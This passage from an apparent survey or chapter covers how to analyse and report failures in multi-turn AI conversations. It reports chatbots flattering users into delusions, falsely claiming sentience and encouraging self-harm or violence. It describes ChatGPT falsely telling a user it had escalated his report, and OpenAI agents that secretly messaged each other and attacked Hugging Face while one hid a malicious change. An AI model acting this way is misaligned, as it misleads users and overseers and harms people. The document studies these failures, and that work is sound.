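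*Hanging in the Balance* (Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) presents a way to find pivotal moments in crisis counselling conversations, when the expected outcome varies widely with what the counsellor might say next. A program predicts the outcome after each of a range of possible replies. Counsellors took longer to respond at the moments it picked out, which suggests that they found them difficult. In the tablets conversation, the moment after U3 might be pivotal, since the assistant could either blame the tablets or suggest calling a pharmacist.

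### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

The most detailed study of this kind for chatbots, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), examines false beliefs that a user and an assistant build up together. It analyses the chat histories of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbot use. The researchers found participants through a survey advertised between September 2025 and January 2026, through journalists who had investigated their stories, and through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots.

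The histories contain 4,761 conversations, with a median length of 14 messages and a maximum of 5,067. GPT-4o was the model in 81 percent of the cases where the researchers could identify it, so the findings may not describe newer models. About half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

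The researchers first read samples of the logs and drafted 53 codes, with guidance from a psychiatrist on the team. They cut these to 28 over several rounds of labelling and discussion. The codes cover five areas:

- sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user), including claims that the user's ideas have grand significance;
- romantic or friendly attachment between user and chatbot;
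- delusional content, such as the chatbot claiming to be sentient or to have abilities it lacks;
- the user's mental health, including isolation;
- thoughts of suicide or violence, and the chatbot's responses to them.

Gemini 3 Flash then labelled all the messages. For each code, it received one message and the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message fitted the code. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for codes about harm.

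Averaged across participants, 65 percent of the chatbot's messages affirmed the user, 37.5 percent attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation, and 21.2 percent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.5 percent of their messages, while the chatbot did so in 29.4 percent of its messages.

### How far to trust the labels

To check Gemini's labels, Moore and colleagues took 20 messages for each code, ten that Gemini had matched to the code and ten chosen at random. Three people labelled each message without seeing Gemini's answer. Agreement among the people was 0.61 on a version of kappa for several labellers, and Gemini's agreement with their majority was 0.57. Both figures are respectable for judgements as subjective as whether a message is flattering.

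The results for the 280 random messages are less reassuring. Gemini found a match in 49 of them, but the majority of the human labellers agreed with only 19 of those. They also found six matches that Gemini had missed, for a total of 25. Across all the codes, Gemini therefore reported about twice as many matches as people did, so some of the percentages above may be much too high.

Gemini's error rate varies by code. People confirmed its label for 13 of the 14 messages it labelled as claims of sentience, but for only 4 of the 13 it labelled as claims of grand significance. The figure for sentience is therefore much more trustworthy than the figure for grand significance.

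Giving Gemini the three preceding messages can also distort counts of sequences, because it can make neighbouring labels match too often. If the chatbot has just declared its love, a labeller may mark an ambiguous "I feel the same" as romantic when it would not have done so elsewhere. The context is often needed to understand a message, but a developer could check for this effect by relabelling a sample with the earlier messages hidden.

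### What followed what

For each pair of codes X and Y, the researchers counted how often Y appeared at least once in the three messages after X. They compared this with a baseline computed from p_Y, the overall share of messages with code Y:

baseline = 1 − (1 − p_Y)³

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

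These factors are odds ratios, so they sound larger than the changes in probability they represent. Gemini labelled 45,086 of roughly 209,500 chatbot messages as romantic, or 21.5 percent, which gives a baseline probability of 52 percent. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises that probability to about 89 percent, or 1.7 times the baseline.

The baseline also combines very different users. Romantic messages make up 21.5 percent of all chatbot messages but only 9.1 percent when each participant counts equally, so a few heavy users must account for many of them. Their chatbots may have written romantic messages constantly, whatever the user had just said. The ratio would then be high for the same reason as in the invented table. Comparing each participant with their own baseline would show how much of the increase remains.

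Moore and colleagues also examined which messages came before long stretches of conversation. For each code, they fitted

log(messages remaining) = β_0 + β_1 · (code present) + β_2 · (fraction of conversation completed) + error

Conversations continued for more than twice as many messages after a message expressing romantic interest as after one without it, and for over 50 percent more after a claim of sentience. This mainly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, and they could be a consequence of that length as easily as a cause. The regression adjusts for f, the fraction of the conversation that is complete. In a conversation of L messages, L(1 − f) remain, so after this adjustment most of the variation left to explain is in L, the total length.

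The most alarming results concern users in crisis. Two researchers checked every user message that Gemini had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts and confirmed 69 and 82 of them respectively. After suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. After violent thoughts, it encouraged violence in 33.3 percent of cases and discouraged it in 16.7 percent. (One passage of the paper gives 17 percent for encouragement, probably in error.)

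Even one such reply can be dangerous, so these cases matter even if they are rare. The percentages are much less certain, because only two participants sent five or more messages with violent thoughts. People also confirmed only three of the ten chatbot messages in the validation sample that Gemini had labelled as facilitating violence.

### A sample without a comparison group

The 19 participants or their families chose to come forward, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. This is a sensible way to study what happens in delusional conversations, but it can't show how common they are or how they differ from other conversations. For example, the sample would not include someone who discussed AI sentience for a month and suffered no harm. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using their codes to classify conversations as delusional.

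The sample is also effectively smaller than its message count suggests, because two participants supplied 48 percent of the messages and messages from the same person are not independent. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, with a new branch whenever a user edits a message or requests another reply. The researchers followed only one branch and left out hidden messages, such as tool results, which can affect the reply. One user pasted the same persona description into many conversations, so the events leading to a failure may begin outside the conversation where it occurs.

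*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a companion study of these logs, fits a statistical model in which user and chatbot each affect the other's later endorsement of delusions. It then compares this model with a version that leaves out the chatbot's influence on the user. The full model fits far better, with a test statistic of 2,988, when about 8 would meet the usual 5 percent threshold. With so many messages, however, even a slight influence could produce a very large statistic. The apparent influence could also arise because both parties were responding to something earlier in the conversation.

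A designed test can avoid bias from who volunteers, because the experimenters decide which conversations take place, but the results then depend on how realistic their users are. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an audit with 56 conversations of 20 turns each, which also compares models accessed through an API with the chat apps that people use.

### The Brooks transcript

Reading one case closely can reveal connections that don't show up in the counts. Over about three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcript of more than a million words. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) focuses on what happened after Brooks realised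 that ChatGPT had misled him.

Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the problem to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for review. When he questioned this, it said that his words had automatically triggered a warning and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not request a review and had no information about automatic warnings.

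By then, the text ChatGPT was working from may well have included its earlier false claims when it wrote the next one. This looks like the same process as in the piece-by-piece tasks, where models built on their own mistaken answers. A count of codes would include each reply as another misrepresentation of ability, but it wouldn't show that the replies formed one story. The count might also be inaccurate, because people confirmed this label for only 5 of the 14 messages to which Gemini gave it in the validation sample.

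Adler also ran the transcript through safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. The classifiers marked more than 85 percent of the ChatGPT messages he checked as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent as affirming that the user was unique (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*). Adler told Fortune that the signal from these classifiers was disconnected from the rest of OpenAI's safety process (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*).

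The company probably had tools that could have drawn attention to this conversation, but it is less clear whether they could have distinguished it from ordinary ones. If the classifiers also flag 80 percent of messages in ordinary chats, a figure of 85 percent is weak evidence of a problem. Adler's case for using the classifiers would be stronger if it included the same figures for a few hundred harmless conversations of similar length.

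Brooks broke free with help from Google's Gemini, according to Nolan, citing The New York Times. This fits the idea that ChatGPT's conversation history kept the story going, but switching to Gemini changed both the history and the model, so either could explain the result. The case is also not an independent check on Moore and colleagues' patterns, since they thank Brooks for helping to connect them with participants. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, according to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026).

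### A simulation with perfectly rational users

Neither the logs nor the Brooks transcript can show what would have happened with a less agreeable chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) approaches this question with a simulation that controls how sycophantic the chatbot is. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

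The user wants to know whether a claim is true, such as whether vaccines are safe. Here it is true, but she starts by giving it a probability of one half. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current beliefs. If she gives the false view a probability of 0.7, she states it 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each supports the truth with probability 0.6 and the false view with probability 0.4.
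3. With probability π, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make the evidence up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her beliefs, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply in favour of the false view multiplies her odds for it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each reply against it divides them by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral when she becomes at least 99 percent sure of the false view within 100 rounds. She reaches the required odds of 99 to 1 once replies in favour outnumber replies against by 12.

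Write b for the probability that she currently gives to the false view. The chance that the next reply supports it is

q = π · b + (1 − π) · 0.4

With an impartial chatbot, π is 0 and q is always 0.4, so the chance of ever reaching a lead of 12 is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8 percent. With π = 0.5, q depends on what she already believes, and it rises above one half once b exceeds 0.6. Two unlucky replies at the start raise b to 0.69, and later replies tend to raise it further. With no limit on the number of rounds, her chance of a spiral is about 31 percent. With π = 1, the chatbot amplifies whichever opinion gets ahead, and half of all conversations end in the false belief.

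In the simulations, the researchers raised π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot. They also tested a chatbot that makes random claims with probability π, regardless of the user's opinion. This replaces π · b with π · 0.5 in the formula, which removes the feedback. Random claims also caused spirals, but fewer than sycophancy did at every setting above zero. The comparison separates the effect of agreement from that of unreliable information.

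Two possible remedies helped without solving the problem. The first limited the chatbot to true evidence, but it could still choose whichever true item suited the user, and spirals remained more common than with an impartial chatbot. The second warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so she estimated π along with the claim. Spirals became much rarer, but sycophancy still raised their rate for π between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the user noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the replies. With both remedies combined, an informed user was more vulnerable to the truthful chatbot than to the one that made up evidence, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

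Because the researchers changed only π, any difference in outcome within the simulation must come from sycophancy. This shows that agreement can strengthen a false belief even in someone who reasons perfectly. It does not show whether agreement had this effect on Brooks or on the people in Moore and colleagues' study.

Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that real models are sycophantic 50 to 70 percent of the time. If the simulation described ordinary use, roughly a third of unsuspecting users would become certain of a falsehood at that rate, which is implausibly many. The simulation's numbers are not forecasts, because real people don't start undecided about every odd idea, and they hear from friends and newspapers as well as from a chatbot.

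The simulation also leaves out how a model's earlier replies contribute to this kind of failure. Its chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, so all the accumulation takes place in the user's mind. A real model also processes its own earlier replies, which could make spirals more likely than the simulation suggests but could also give the model a chance to detect its mistake.

### When models talk to each other

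When models talk only to each other, all the accumulation takes place in the transcripts they read. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. One side supported a statement and the other opposed it. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired two different models.

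An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points. To look for attractors, the researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic. When models debated copies of themselves, their replies started close together, then moved toward a different region for each model. The same pattern appeared when neither side had a position to defend, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions.

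One of the paper's statistics is weaker than it appears. For each model, the paper divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints, and treats any ratio above 1 as separation. But the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the squared distance between their centres plus both of their spreads, so the ratio exceeds 1 even if the two models' endpoints have the same centre. The repeated runs are better evidence, though a stronger test would be to push a conversation off course and check whether it returns.

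When different models debated, the researchers measured how much closer together they ended:

contraction = 1 − (distance between their final replies) / (distance between their final replies when each debated itself)

The average over 17 pairs was 23.6 percent. Some of this may reflect shared subject matter, because two models in one debate answer the same points, while the comparison replies come from separate debates. Some models were also influenced more than others. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 66.5 percent of the way from its usual endpoint toward its partner's, measured along the line between them, while Claude Haiku moved 26.6 percent.

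A judge model's ratings of the replies help interpret these movements. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself more than the other models, and its partners began to do so too. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 drew more flattery from their partners. Flattery can evidently spread between speakers without any human need for approval. But in debates without assigned positions, the models settled on stable opinions rather than becoming steadily more extreme like the users in the delusional conversations.

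This difference may come from what people bring to a conversation. A person has hopes and fears about the subject, remembers it the next day, and can come back with a new theory or a second opinion. The debating models had none of this. They began each debate afresh, with equivalent information and fixed roles, and neither could leave. The debates were also about public controversies, on which models' positions may be more settled than on one user's private discovery. The results apply most directly to AI agents that work together. For conversations with people, they suggest chatbot behaviors to look for, such as flattery that grows when the other speaker flatters back.

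## What a failure report should contain

A developer who has replayed the tablets conversation and searched for similar ones has failure rates, counts and perhaps a dependence graph. A colleague choosing a fix and an auditor deciding whether to believe the developer's conclusions both need a written account of what these results mean. The table lists the questions these readers are likely to ask, the evidence that would answer each one, and the mistake that tends to follow if the answer is missing.

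| Question | Evidence | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, in order? | The transcript, system prompt and model version | Readers blame the last or most alarming message |
| Which turns were influential? | Failure rates from replays, with turns replaced separately and together | The developer fixes a turn that made no difference |
| What did each side contribute? | Cited turns from both user and assistant | The developer blocks the user's request and leaves the assistant's errors alone |
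| What change would have prevented the failure? | Replays with the change in place | The fix removes one cause and leaves another |
| How often does the path recur? | Counts in failed and harmless conversations | A common fault passes for a freak event, or the reverse |
| How sure is the finding? | Number of replays, confidence intervals, failure rate with nothing changed | Readers mistake random variation for an effect |
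| What did nobody examine? | A list of missing records and untested explanations | Readers assume that someone checked and found nothing |

A failure report should assess influence and contribution separately, because an influential turn may not be to blame. Ranking the turns only by effect would put the user's request for a plan (U5) first, ahead of the assistant's own claims in A2 and A3.

The list of untested explanations is the easiest part of a failure report to leave out, because there are no results to remind the writer of them.

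The writer should also label each statement as an observation, an experimental result or an inference. An observation is something a reader can check in the transcript or the logs. An experimental result comes from a replay. An inference goes beyond both, so another reader could reasonably reject it.

### A report on the tablets conversation

The report below uses the invented replay counts from earlier, and its recurrence figures are also invented.

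> **Order of events.** The assistant advised a tired patient to see the doctor (A1), then agreed that doctors overlook this sort of thing (A2). When the patient felt better after skipping two doses (U3), the assistant blamed the tablets (A3). It explained how people stop taking them and included a warning (A4), but it left the warning out of the plan it wrote next (A5, the failure turn). (Observation) **Influential turns.** The unchanged conversation failed in 16 of 20 replays. It failed in 15 when neutral text replaced A2, in 9 when neutral text replaced A3, and in 2 when both were replaced. (Experiment) **Contributions.** The user asked for a plan (U5). The assistant supplied the claims about doctors (A2) and the tablets (A3). (Observation) Either claim may be enough to make stopping look reasonable. (Inference) **Prevention.** Removing both claims prevented most failures. (Experiment)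 Training the assistant not to make them should help. (Inference) **Recurrence.** In 400 conversations about stopping a medicine, the assistant omitted the warning in 12 of the 30 where it had blamed the medicine and in 37 of the other 370. (Observation) **Confidence.** Replacing A3 lowered the failure rate by 35 points (95 percent interval, 7 to 63). Replacing both replies lowered it by 70 (48 to 92). (Experiment) **Not examined.** Nobody replaced A4, so it remains possible that the assistant dropped the warning because it had just given one. Nobody tested a cautious A3, a user who reacts to the changed replies, or another version of the model.

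The marks matter most where the report comes close to making a recommendation. Replacing A3 with "Acknowledged." is useful in an experiment, but no product could send that reply to a worried patient, so the advice about training remains an inference until someone tests a better A3. The recurrence figures are only an observation because the 30 users whose assistant blamed the medicine may already have been more determined to stop taking it.

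A saliency map of A5 would have given nine numbers, probably with U5 and U3 near the top. The developer could have used them to choose which turns to replay first, but not to learn that A2 matters mainly once A3 has changed, that A4 still had the warning, or whether other patients get the same plan. But the map would have taken seconds to compute, while the report took 80 replays and 400 labelled conversations.

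### Summaries written by language models

Few teams could write such reports by hand for thousands of failures. A language model can draft the order of events, and research on conversations between people suggests how to instruct it. *How Did We Get Here?* (2024) studies online conversations and asks a model to summarize each one in at most 80 words, leaving out topics, claims and arguments and describing how the speakers' feelings, intentions and strategies change or persist. *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics* (2025) defines a conversation's trajectory in much the same way, by its changes in tone, its patterns of interaction, the speakers' strategies, and the order in which these occur.

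A summary of the tablets conversation in this style might be: "The assistant defers to an expert. The user expresses distrust, and the assistant sides with the user and becomes more certain. The user moves from describing a problem to asking for instructions, and the assistant complies." The same words would fit a conversation about ignoring a solicitor's advice, so the summary is useful for finding conversations on other subjects that follow the same path, where a search for "tablets" would find nothing. But the summary doesn't mention that the assistant left out a warning, which is a fact about content, so a failure report also needs the ordinary details.

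The 2025 paper also has a model write a new conversation from a topic and a trajectory summary. A developer could use this step to check a draft. If the new conversation takes a different path from the original, the summary has probably left something out.

### When a fluent story supplies the cause

An example summary in *How Did We Get Here?* describes one speaker supporting another's argument, "which leads Speaker2 to adamantly defend their argument." A transcript can show that the defence came after the support, but not that Speaker2 would have given way without it.

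The main objection to written accounts of failures is that a story in which each step leads to the next looks complete even if the writer guessed every link. Readers treat a column of scores with some caution because it looks unfinished.

Language models can write reasons for a verdict that someone else has already reached. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training set of 2,177 conversations in which a user tries to get harmful material out of a model. Human annotators, who knew the attacker's aim from the start, labelled each turn for the type and severity of harm. The researchers then gave the labels to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the reasoning for each turn. That text may be good for training a safety filter, which was its purpose, but it is poor evidence that a label is right, because Claude would probably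 have written equally fluent reasons for a wrong one. A model's explanation of its own failure is also poor evidence, because models asked to explain their failures mark turns in almost every conversation, including harmless ones.

The best reply to the objection is to require a cited turn and a replay result for every causal sentence. "After A3, the assistant left out the warning" describes only the order of events, so the transcript is enough to support it. Supporting "The assistant left out the warning because of A3" also requires the failure rates with and without A3. If nobody has run the replays, the writer can use "after" or mark the sentence as an inference. A program can do much of the checking by searching for words such as "because", "led to" and "prevented", confirming that the cited turn exists, and comparing the counts with the replay log.

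A report that passes these checks can still mislead. The writer chooses which turns to replay, and a report on A3 alone could be correct in every sentence without mentioning A2. Readers may also infer more than the replays support. In the replays, the failure is rarer when neutral text replaces A3, but replays alone can't establish whether A3 "convinced" the model that stopping was sensible, because that is a claim about its internal workings. The rule is still worth having because it lets readers separate the tested links from the guesses.

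### Docent and Petri

Developers with thousands of transcripts already use language models to search and compare them. With Transluce's *Docent Agent*, for example, a user asks a question about a collection of AI agent runs. The tool queries a database and has a language model read individual transcripts, then writes a report that cites the runs behind each claim.

The reading of transcripts can follow a written plan. In one common arrangement, according to Transluce, a model checks each transcript separately against the same rubric, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and another step groups the results. The plan records each step's prompts and outputs, so an auditor can trace how a conclusion was reached.

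Transluce recommends a check that is especially useful for explaining failures when one model version does worse than another. The user compares failed and successful runs of the same task, then asks whether the faults found account for the difference in scores. Suppose a new version fails 45 of 100 tasks and the old version failed 30. If the new version gave up early in 20 of its failures and the old version did so in 18, giving up early explains only about 2 of the 15 extra failures. A report could cite all 20 of the new version's runs accurately and still be wrong to call giving up early the main reason for the drop.

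Citing only the run is also imprecise when the transcript is long. A report that makes a causal claim should identify the particular turn and include a replay. The UK's AI Security Institute gives a more basic reason to read transcripts: some failures come from bugs or refusals and don't reflect what the model can do. The institute and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for reading transcripts.

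Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, creates new conversations instead of reading old ones. AlternativeTo's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool* (2025) describes an auditor agent that holds simulated conversations with the model being tested and a judge agent that scores the transcripts for traits such as deception and flattery. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make it harder for a model to notice it is being tested. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs. Version 3.0, released at the same time, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the tested model independently (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026).

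A developer could have Petri's auditor play 100 patients who distrust their doctors, count how often the model omits the warning, and repeat the test after a fix. This would show how easily the model fails under those conditions, but not how often real patients run into the failure, because the developer decided what the simulated patients would be like. The judge's scores also don't identify which turn caused the failure, because they describe how the whole conversation turned out.

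### How METR reconstructed an attack by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they had found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how its investigators reconstructed the events. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

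Much of the work was tracing each message to the agents that wrote and read it. This is like drawing a dependence graph, except that the arrows run between transcripts. These arrows are better supported than ones based on attention weights, because the transcripts record what each agent wrote and opened.

Putting events in order took more effort because the transcripts gave only rough start and end times for each run and no times for single actions. The investigators searched for moments when an agent had received the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between by counting steps. To test the estimates, they hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. However, known times tend to occur in clusters, so the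 test barely measures accuracy in stretches that have few of them. The worst error was about nine hours, which could place a cause after its effect.

The investigators also estimated how much they were missing, which few failure reports do. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They picked 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only 3 of those 15 to an agent in their set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found 6. Either way, most of the relevant activity was outside that set. This finding changed the investigation, and OpenAI later supplied a much broader set. When the investigators repeated the test with a new sample, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely agent behind 6 more.

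Three people could not read so much text, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and wrote well over a thousand pages of it. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had described a malicious code change as innocent, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR also could not rule out that the analysis agents were deceiving it deliberately, since GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the attack.

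METR could establish what the agents did and quote the reasons they wrote down, but it could not replay a run with one message removed because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents. Commenters on LessWrong's page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* raised this limitation, along with the narrow range of dates and OpenAI's right to redact the text. One replied that OpenAI had at least invited the investigators back twice when their data proved incomplete. The tests of timing and completeness make METR's account of the order of events fairly trustworthy, but any claim about what would have prevented the attack has much weaker support.

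Around the time of the investigation, METR also called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wanted independent researchers to do this work or at least review it.

### What EU rules require

Article 55 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) already requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models (those with "systemic risk") to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply.

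The code's safety chapter, in the copy published as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists nine kinds of information. One is "the chain of events that (directly or indirectly) led to the serious incident". Another is a root cause analysis, which must describe the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. Companies must also report related patterns, such as data on near misses, and record any required information they don't yet have.

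The chain of events belongs in the first report. The deadline runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The root cause analysis can come later. The company has to update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

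This order is sensible because a company can establish the sequence from its logs in a few days, while replays take longer. But the first account, written before any experiment, could become the accepted explanation. The list of required information doesn't include replays, a comparison with harmless conversations, or labels that separate observation from inference, so a company could satisfy the list's wording with a plausible story. It could also send all seven answers in the table above, since most of them fit under the code's headings. The European Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, and its fields follow the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

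Most of the failures discussed so far would fall outside these rules. The 15-day deadline would apply if the patient with the tablets came to serious harm, but if nothing happened, the conversation would count at most as a near miss and might appear only as background in a report on another incident. The chapter also covers only model providers, so it places no duty on a small company that builds a health chatbot on someone else's model.

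### Privacy of users' transcripts

A failure report cites turns so that readers can check them, but the tablets conversation contains a person's medical history and their opinion of a doctor. The EU code lets companies redact reports as far as other EU law requires. Under the code, companies also keep the documentation for at least five years, which is a long time to store someone's medical information.

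Removing personal details can damage the evidence. MTAG-Probe often marked different turns after researchers paraphrased the user's messages, and an assistant may respond differently too. After changing the patient's condition, age and phrasing, for example, a developer can test for this by replaying the redacted conversation. If the assistant fails about as often as it did with the original, and changing A2 and A3 has the same effect, the developer can publish the new version and restrict access to the original. Twenty replays of each would be too few to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 80 percent from one of 60. If the failure disappears, one of the altered details probably contributed to it.

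Readers also need to know which words are original. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly braces. The aim was to protect trade secrets, but the same convention would work for a user's messages.

Counting a pattern across many conversations exposes far more people's messages than explaining one failure. People whose conversations turn up in an automatic search may never know, unlike the participants in Moore and colleagues' study, who chose to hand over their chat histories. But counting requires much less information about each person. Once a model has labelled the messages and people have checked a sample, the developer can keep the labels and delete the text, unless the conversation is part of an incident the company has to document.

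## Testing whether explanations help developers and auditors

A failure report like the one on the tablets conversation takes far more work to produce than a saliency map. The extra work is justified only if a developer with the report makes a better fix, or an auditor reaches a better judgement, than someone who has only the transcript. To test this, researchers have to give people explanations and measure what those people do.

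Many evaluations of explanations do not measure whether they help developers or auditors. Subramanian and colleagues, for example, call an attribution useful if removing the evidence it marks weakens the unsafe behaviour. This test measures faithfulness and involves no readers, so an attribution could pass it and still leave a developer unsure what to change.

Other evaluations measure how much people like an explanation. In *CafGa* (2025), four experts compared attributions that people made with a new tool to those from two automatic methods. They rated the human-made ones most helpful in 64 percent of comparisons, but this doesn't show that the attributions improved their understanding of the model. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), participants rated attributions separately for faithfulness and usefulness, and the two ratings of the same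 example did not differ significantly. This is unsurprising because readers can't observe what drove the model and can judge only whether the highlighted words look sensible.

### Tasks with a right answer

Researchers can measure how useful an explanation is if they give readers a task and already know the correct answer. The table lists tasks that match what developers and auditors do.

| Reader | Task | Score |
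|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find the cause | Share of cases in which the developer names the turns that replays show to be influential |
| Developer | Predict a changed conversation | Squared gap between the predicted failure rate and the rate in replays |
| Developer | Make a fix | Fall in the failure rate on conversations the developer has not read |
| Auditor | Find a hidden fault | Share of planted faults found, and share of sound systems wrongly accused |
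| Auditor | Judge severity and recurrence | Gap between the auditor's estimates and an expert panel's rating or a measured frequency |
| Auditor | Reach the same verdict as others | Cohen's kappa between auditors who work separately |

Asking developers to predict a failure rate tests their understanding more strictly than asking them to name a cause. In the invented replays of the tablets conversation, the failure rate was 0.80 with nothing replaced and 0.10 with both A2 and A3 replaced. A developer who knows only the effects of replacing each reply separately, 0.05 and 0.35, would probably subtract both from 0.80 and predict 0.40. The squared error is (0.40 − 0.10)², or 0.09. A developer who suspects that either reply alone is enough to cause the failure might predict 0.15, for a squared error of 0.0025.

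A fix needs testing on other conversations because it may work only on the one that prompted it. Suppose the developer adds an instruction about blood-pressure tablets to the system prompt. The tablets conversation now ends safely, but a patient on a different medicine may still get a plan without a warning. The test set should also include harmless questions, because an assistant could pass the safety tests by refusing to discuss medicine at all.

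When estimating how often a failure recurs, an auditor who has read one alarming transcript might guess that half of all conversations about stopping a medicine fail. In the invented sample of 400 such conversations, 49 failed, or about 12 percent. Agreement between auditors is useful only alongside the other scores, because auditors who have all read the same wrong report may agree perfectly.

Researchers should also record time. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), a 103-participant study of error messages for programmers, measured whether each person fixed the code within three attempts, how many attempts they needed, and how long a successful fix took. The time for successful fixes can mislead on its own, because a better message may help slower programmers succeed, which raises the average.

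Misplaced confidence is easy to measure if participants state how sure they are:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are right

If ten auditors are 90 percent sure on average and six are right, their overconfidence is 0.30. An explanation that raises auditors' confidence but not their accuracy does harm because they stop looking sooner.

### Predicting what a model will do

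In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested how well 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics could predict models' outputs. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some students took part twice, and the researchers analysed 2,166 answers.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output, and predicted what the model would do with an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. This is close to asking a developer what would happen if A3 changed.

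The design blocks two easy ways to score well. In the forward test, students make predictions on examples that were not explained, so they can't get the answers from the explanations. The model is also wrong on half of the inputs, so a student who always gives the correct label will do no better than chance.

The researchers tested five kinds of explanation. LIME scores words or other features by fitting a linear model around one input, much as ContextCite does for sentences. The prototype method shows a similar example that the model has learned to compare inputs with. The composite explanation combined the other four. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last combines both datasets.

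| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

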